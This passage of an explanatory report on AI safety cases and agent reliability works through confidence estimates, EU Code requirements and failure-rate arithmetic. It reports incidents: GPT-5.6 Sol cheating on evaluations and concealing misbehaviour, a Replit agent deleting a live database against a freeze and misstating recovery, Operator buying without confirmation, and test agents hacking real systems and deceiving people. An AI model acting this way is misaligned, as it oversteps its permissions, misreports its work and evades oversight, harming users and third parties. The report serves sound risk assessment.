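If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is the product of their probabilities, or 0.43. The argument also relies on four background assumptions, one of which is that a drill of the emergency procedure represents a real emergency. Including these lowers the result to 0.2. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts (0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and those about the assumptions) from 1. The doubts add up to more than 1, so this method gives a confidence of zero.

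For 95% confidence in this one claim, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. With 50 components, a more realistic number for a whole safety case, each would need 99.9%. Nobody can be that confident in predicting how fast a company will react to an attack it has never seen. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reaching high numerical confidence is a serious challenge, and leave open whether any practical method can do it for catastrophic risks.

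The low numbers are partly a result of the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one that omits its assumptions. The claims are also not really independent, because the same team and budget may support all of them. Separate arguments for the same conclusion could raise confidence. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound.

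The starting probabilities are another problem. Barrett and colleagues tried estimating them with language models instead of human experts, using a procedure based on the Delphi method, in which experts compare their reasons and revise their estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

They found the exercise useful mainly because it exposes weak points. In the example, a developer would learn that the claim about monitoring is the least certain, and so should improve monitoring first. They also recommended that outsiders search for flaws, since a team that wants its system to be safe tends to overlook them. An outside review of a missile defence system, for instance, found a risk of accidental launch.

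### Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

Companies that develop advanced AI usually have a safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required above them. A test result below a threshold shows that the company has followed its framework, but not that the threshold is set at the right level. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to explain why systems below the thresholds are safe enough.

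A developer can say that a model has not reached a threshold only if the upper end of the model's estimated range is below that threshold. If the threshold lies within the range, the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it. For example, METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If a framework set a threshold at 24 hours, the estimate would be below it, but the developer could not rule it out because 24 hours is within the interval.

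When a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, it has no inability argument at that threshold, because the upper bound on the model's ability is too high to support one. The model may still lack the ability, but the developer needs either better evidence or the safeguards it would use for a model above the threshold.

In June 2026, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR had no reliable time horizon on which to base this judgement, because Sol had cheated. It had stronger measured evidence for its judgement on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since the upper end of its interval for that model's time horizon was 350 minutes.

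The conclusion about Sol is plausible, but it covers only research done without people. A model that cannot replace a research team might still make one much faster.

METR focused on Sol's capabilities because it thinks that, for current models, limited capabilities do more to prevent catastrophic loss of control than safe aims do. It expects the safety of a model's aims to matter more as models improve. Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these problems and told METR about them. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR does not think testing before release can settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

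OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

For models close to a threshold, the AI Security Institute recommends relying less on claims of inability and more on safeguards. Small errors in the test or in the choice of threshold matter more as test results approach the threshold. Some inability claims are still necessary. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse has to show that the system cannot intentionally cause harm.

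OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include programs that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. If an attack has four stages and the safeguards independently halve the chance of passing each, the chance of completing all four falls to a sixteenth of what it was. The reduction is smaller if the attacker can keep retrying a blocked stage without losing progress.

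### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, gives detailed rules for how developers should use measured limits. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

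The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Testers can adjust the computing budget, scaffold, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code's requirement, notes that elicitation effort must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens would therefore be hard to defend for a model whose users can pay for 50 million.

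Companies must define measurable levels of risk based on capability, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions. Each must justify its margin in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

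The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. This requirement makes the sixth premise of the inability argument explicit, and the Code links it to rules on re-testing.

| Situation | What the company has to do |
| --- | --- |
| The model reaches a point set in advance, such as an amount of training computation or wider access for users | Run lighter tests |
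| The company is about to put the model on the market | Complete a full risk assessment |
| New tools, larger computing budgets, a serious incident or better test methods materially undermine the justification | Update the report within a reasonable time |
| The company plans to release a change that would materially undermine the justification | Complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change |
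| Six months have passed and the model is among the company's most capable on the market | Update the report, unless an exemption applies |

A model is exempt from the six-month update if its capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and resources have not changed, but the company may not know whether they have. If outsiders build a better scaffold, an unchanged model can do more, and the company will find out only if it monitors public use or tests the model again. The Code requires such monitoring and requires companies to give independent evaluators access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

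The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The sources of risk they must consider include the number of users and the number, ability and motivation of people who might misuse the model. These requirements cover the factors in the formula for expected harm, although a company that uses words instead of numbers does not have to multiply them.

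A business that deploys an agent has to estimate some of these factors itself, because the developer doesn't know how many attempts the agent could make in that business or how much harm a success would do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation through a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The manufacturer could build its own safety case more easily if the developer supplied one for the underlying model, but the paper found that AI developers do not currently make these available to customers.

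## Risks from failed tasks and from actions outside the task

A ceiling on an agent's success rate limits only the harms that require the agent to succeed. It also implies a minimum failure rate, and failures can cause accidents. An agent that completes at most 98% of its tasks fails at least 2% of them. If it handles refunds, in some of those failures it will send money to the wrong card or delete a customer's records.

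Someone assessing the risk of accidents therefore needs to know how low the success rate could be. Suppose an agent passes 98 of 100 independent test runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could be as high as 99.6%, or about 36 failures in 10,000 tasks. It could also be as low as 93.8%, or about 620 failures, and a company should prepare for this higher number.

### Frequency times severity

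The average harm from failures is their frequency multiplied by their severity. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and succeeds at 98% of them. Human reviewers catch 90% of the failures, and 1% of failures are severe, such as losing a customer's records.

uncaught failures per day = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20

severe uncaught failures per day = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2

The company can expect a severe failure about every five days, or 73 a year. If these failures occur at random, about a quarter of weeks will have none, so a first week without one is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

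| Change | Uncaught failures per day | Severe uncaught failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | One every 5 days |
| 100,000 tasks a day | 200 | Two a day |
| 95% success | 50 | One every 2 days |
| 99% success | 10 | One every 10 days |
| Reviewers catch 50% | 100 | One a day |
| Reviewers catch 99% | 2 | One every 50 days |
| 10% of failures are severe | 20 | Two a day |
| 0.1% of failures are severe | 20 | One every 50 days |

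Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the harm, even though the difference looks small on a leaderboard. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch minor and severe failures at the same rate. If they catch 90% of all failures but only half of the severe ones, a severe failure gets through every day.

Multiplying frequency by severity gives an average, which can describe risk poorly. The safety score from Rabanser and colleagues multiplies the two, and they cite Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, as the source of the formula. But Kaplan and Garrick call the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, and define risk as a list of everything that could go wrong, with the probability and consequence of each item. They object that a product treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. For example, twenty mistakes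 a day at $50 each cost $1,000 a day on average, and so does one loss of $1 million every 1,000 days. A small business can budget for the mistakes, but the single loss could bankrupt it.

The next table applies their method to the 20 uncaught failures, with invented costs.

| Uncaught failure | Number per day | Cost of each | Average cost per day | Failures per day at least this costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
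| Wrong figure in a reply | 15 | $10 | $150 | 20 |
| Refund to the wrong card | 4.8 | $200 | $960 | 5 |
| Lost customer records | 0.2 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 0.2 |

Plotting the last column against cost gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Lost records make up 1% of the failures but 78% of the average cost, so the company would gain little from having fewer wrong figures.

No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from whatever evidence exists. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, but this is weak evidence if the agent has been in use for only a month.

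### What real failures show about severity

Incident reports cannot show how often failures happen, because nobody publishes how many similar runs went well. They are more useful for showing what makes a failure serious.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. The deletion would have been far more serious if Lemkin had had no way to undo it or had believed the agent. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its system for undoing changes and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit the damage even if the agent makes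 such mistakes just as often.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought eggs for about $31 including fees without its user's approval. In a Washington Post account reprinted by the NZ Herald, a journalist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged in to a grocery service that stored his credit card, and Operator placed the order while he was away from his computer. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so. The loss was small, but with the same card and the same missing confirmation, Operator could have bought something much more expensive. The company or user therefore needs to judge the severity of such a failure by what the agent has permission to do.

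New York City's chatbot for business owners could only answer questions, but following a wrong answer could still cause harm. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. According to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), ten journalists asked it the same question and got incorrect answers. Such an error can reach every business that asks, and may harm workers and tenants who never used the chatbot. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but this left users to check the answers themselves when they were asking because they did not know the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports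 that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, more than two years after its release.

The organisation that deploys the system may have to pay for such errors. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline argued in a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

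### How well people catch errors

The reviewers' 90% catch rate in the example is an assumption, and there is little research from which to estimate the real rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, call collaboration between people and agents "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". They know of no studies of people and agents working together on multi-step tasks.

The incidents suggest that a reviewer needs something to compare an agent's report with to catch an error. In another of the journalist's tests, Operator reported that it had found him an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so the figure seemed too low, and he saw in the browser that the plan was $13 cheaper than his current one. A reviewer who did not know his current price might have accepted the $13 figure.

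A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the agent's results. If the reviewers find 90 of 100, their true catch rate could be as low as 84% at 95% confidence. In the example, an 84% catch rate would mean 33 uncaught failures a day and a severe one about every three days. The true rate could be even lower if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own.

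Reviewing everything also takes a lot of work. At two minutes per task, reviewing 10,000 tasks takes 333 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 42 people. Reviewers' attention will probably lapse, since 49 of every 50 results are correct. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking AI's work, was the most common concern about AI.

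The company could instead review only the 1,000 tasks on which the agent reports the least confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to its failures, those tasks contain only a tenth of the failures, and 182 of the 200 get through each day. If those tasks contain 80% of the failures, 56 get through. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, newer models' confidence was no better than older models' at singling out failures.

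### Whether a person approves the output

In the example, an unreviewed agent would need a success rate of 99.8% to cause as few uncaught failures as the reviewed agent does at 98%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is final. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works on its own. In their view, this is why coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes.

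Approval gives this protection only if it comes before the action and does not depend on the agent to request it. Operator's user was supposed to approve each purchase, but Operator had to ask him first. If the grocery service or the bank had required him to confirm the payment, he could still have stopped the purchase despite Operator's mistake.

Human approval also protects only against problems the reviewer can see. A programmer who reads an agent's proposed fix can reject it, but may not notice that the agent deleted a file while testing the fix. Someone has to review or restrict the agent's intermediate actions as well as check the final result.

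### Raising a system above its agent's success rate

Automated checks and retries can make a system more reliable than the agent alone. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time, adding a perfect check and one independent retry raises the system's success rate to 99.96%. Real checks miss some failures, and retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

The table shows what happens to 10,000 tasks if the check catches 90% of wrong results and accepts all correct ones. The system retries a task at most once, and if the result still fails the check, the system sends it to a person.

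| Design | Correct | Wrong and undetected | Passed to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 9,800 | 200 | 0 |
| Check, no retry | 9,800 | 20 | 180 |
| Check and independent retry | 9,976 | 20 | 3 |
| Check and a retry that always fails again | 9,800 | 38 | 162 |

An independent retry saves people a lot of work but does not reduce the number of undetected failures. That requires a better check. If the agent always fails the same tasks and the check's mistakes are random, retrying nearly doubles the undetected failures, because each wrong result gets a second chance to pass. If the check always rejects the same error, the number of undetected failures would stay at 20.

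Retries can also do harm if the failed attempt had an effect. An agent that sent a refund to the wrong card and tries again may pay twice, so the system has to undo the first attempt before it allows another. Changes to a draft document are easy to undo, but it may be impossible to take back a sent email. Researchers at Princeton University consider ways to undo actions especially important for automation, where nobody catches errors before they take effect.

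Another approach is to have three agents do the task and accept the majority's result. If each succeeds 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If they all fail on the same tasks, voting does not improve reliability. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents often share training data and make related errors. The same problem affects an agent that monitors another agent. A conventional program that blocks refunds above $500 is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the agent, but it covers only the cases its programmers anticipated.

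### Targets from safety-critical engineering

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. A 99.999% success rate means one failure in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

| Target success rate | Failures allowed | Failure-free runs needed | Cost at $10 per run |
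| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million |

If one run fails, the strictest target requires about 474,000 runs in total. A company with 10,000 tasks a day would complete 300,000 in a month of ordinary use, but any failures would affect its customers, and someone would have to notice them.

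Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a far stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Engineers also rely on the design. Aviation standards require critical software to behave the same way every time, and nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

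Comparing an agent's 98% success rate with aviation's target exaggerates the gap, because that target covers only catastrophes. It is also a rate per flight hour, not per task. In the refund example, the agent and its reviewers together let through one severe failure in 50,000 tasks, and this is the rate to compare with a target for severe failures. The company could show that the true rate is no higher than this with 150,000 runs in which no severe failure got through.

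Engineers can set such targets because they agree on what counts as a failure, how people will use the system and in what conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of this is settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, receive requests that nobody listed in advance, and work with websites and databases that keep changing. Even 300,000 refunds processed without error would be little evidence of how an agent will perform after the shop changes its returns policy.

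Whether agents will soon reach these targets is a matter of judgement. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that reliability will keep improving in a straight line, which would make it perfect in about three years. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before, although they acknowledge that they could be wrong. Their benchmarks are too small to settle the question. An agent that passed all five runs of the 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate of 2.3%, even if every run counted as independent evidence.

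### Actions outside the task

An agent can also do harm that its success rate doesn't measure. If it refunds the right card and then emails the customer's address to a stranger, a check of only the shop's database will count the run as a success. AppWorld's tests would catch an unwanted change in its simulated apps, but no check can cover everything that an agent connected to the internet might affect.

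In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American reports that one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another test, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. A check that looked only at whether they got into a site of that name would have recorded a success.

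Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in its own cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Some of these actions involved deceiving real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

About 8% of the runs therefore included at least one such action. This is a better measure than the number of actions, because Axios reports that all 19 came from "a few connected behaviors". But the rate varied widely between models. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, Mythos would have acted outside the scope in about half of its runs. An even split would also have given each of the five models with no recorded incidents about 17 runs, too few to rule out a rate as high as 16%.

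The rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* cautions that the results do not show how the companies' products will behave in ordinary use. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knew of no resulting real-world harm but considered the matter serious.

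A low success rate may even make actions outside the task more likely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the test tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents to try more unusual methods. If agents are more likely to try unpermitted methods when permitted ones fail, a test of easy tasks would underestimate the risk, and an assessor who took a low score as reassurance would overlook it.

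Testers should therefore measure unrequested actions separately, as the share of runs in which the agent does something outside its permitted scope. They have to define that scope in advance and record the agent's actions throughout each run, whether or not it completes the task. The tools, permissions and filters should match those in deployment, and some of the tasks should be impossible. AISI's monitoring was not set up to watch its tests in real time. AISI now recommends monitoring that can block such actions immediately, and allowing internet access only where a test needs it.

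If an agent took an unrequested action in one run out of 10,000, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would see about one such action a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take about 30,000 independent runs without an unrequested action, even if the agent completed every task.
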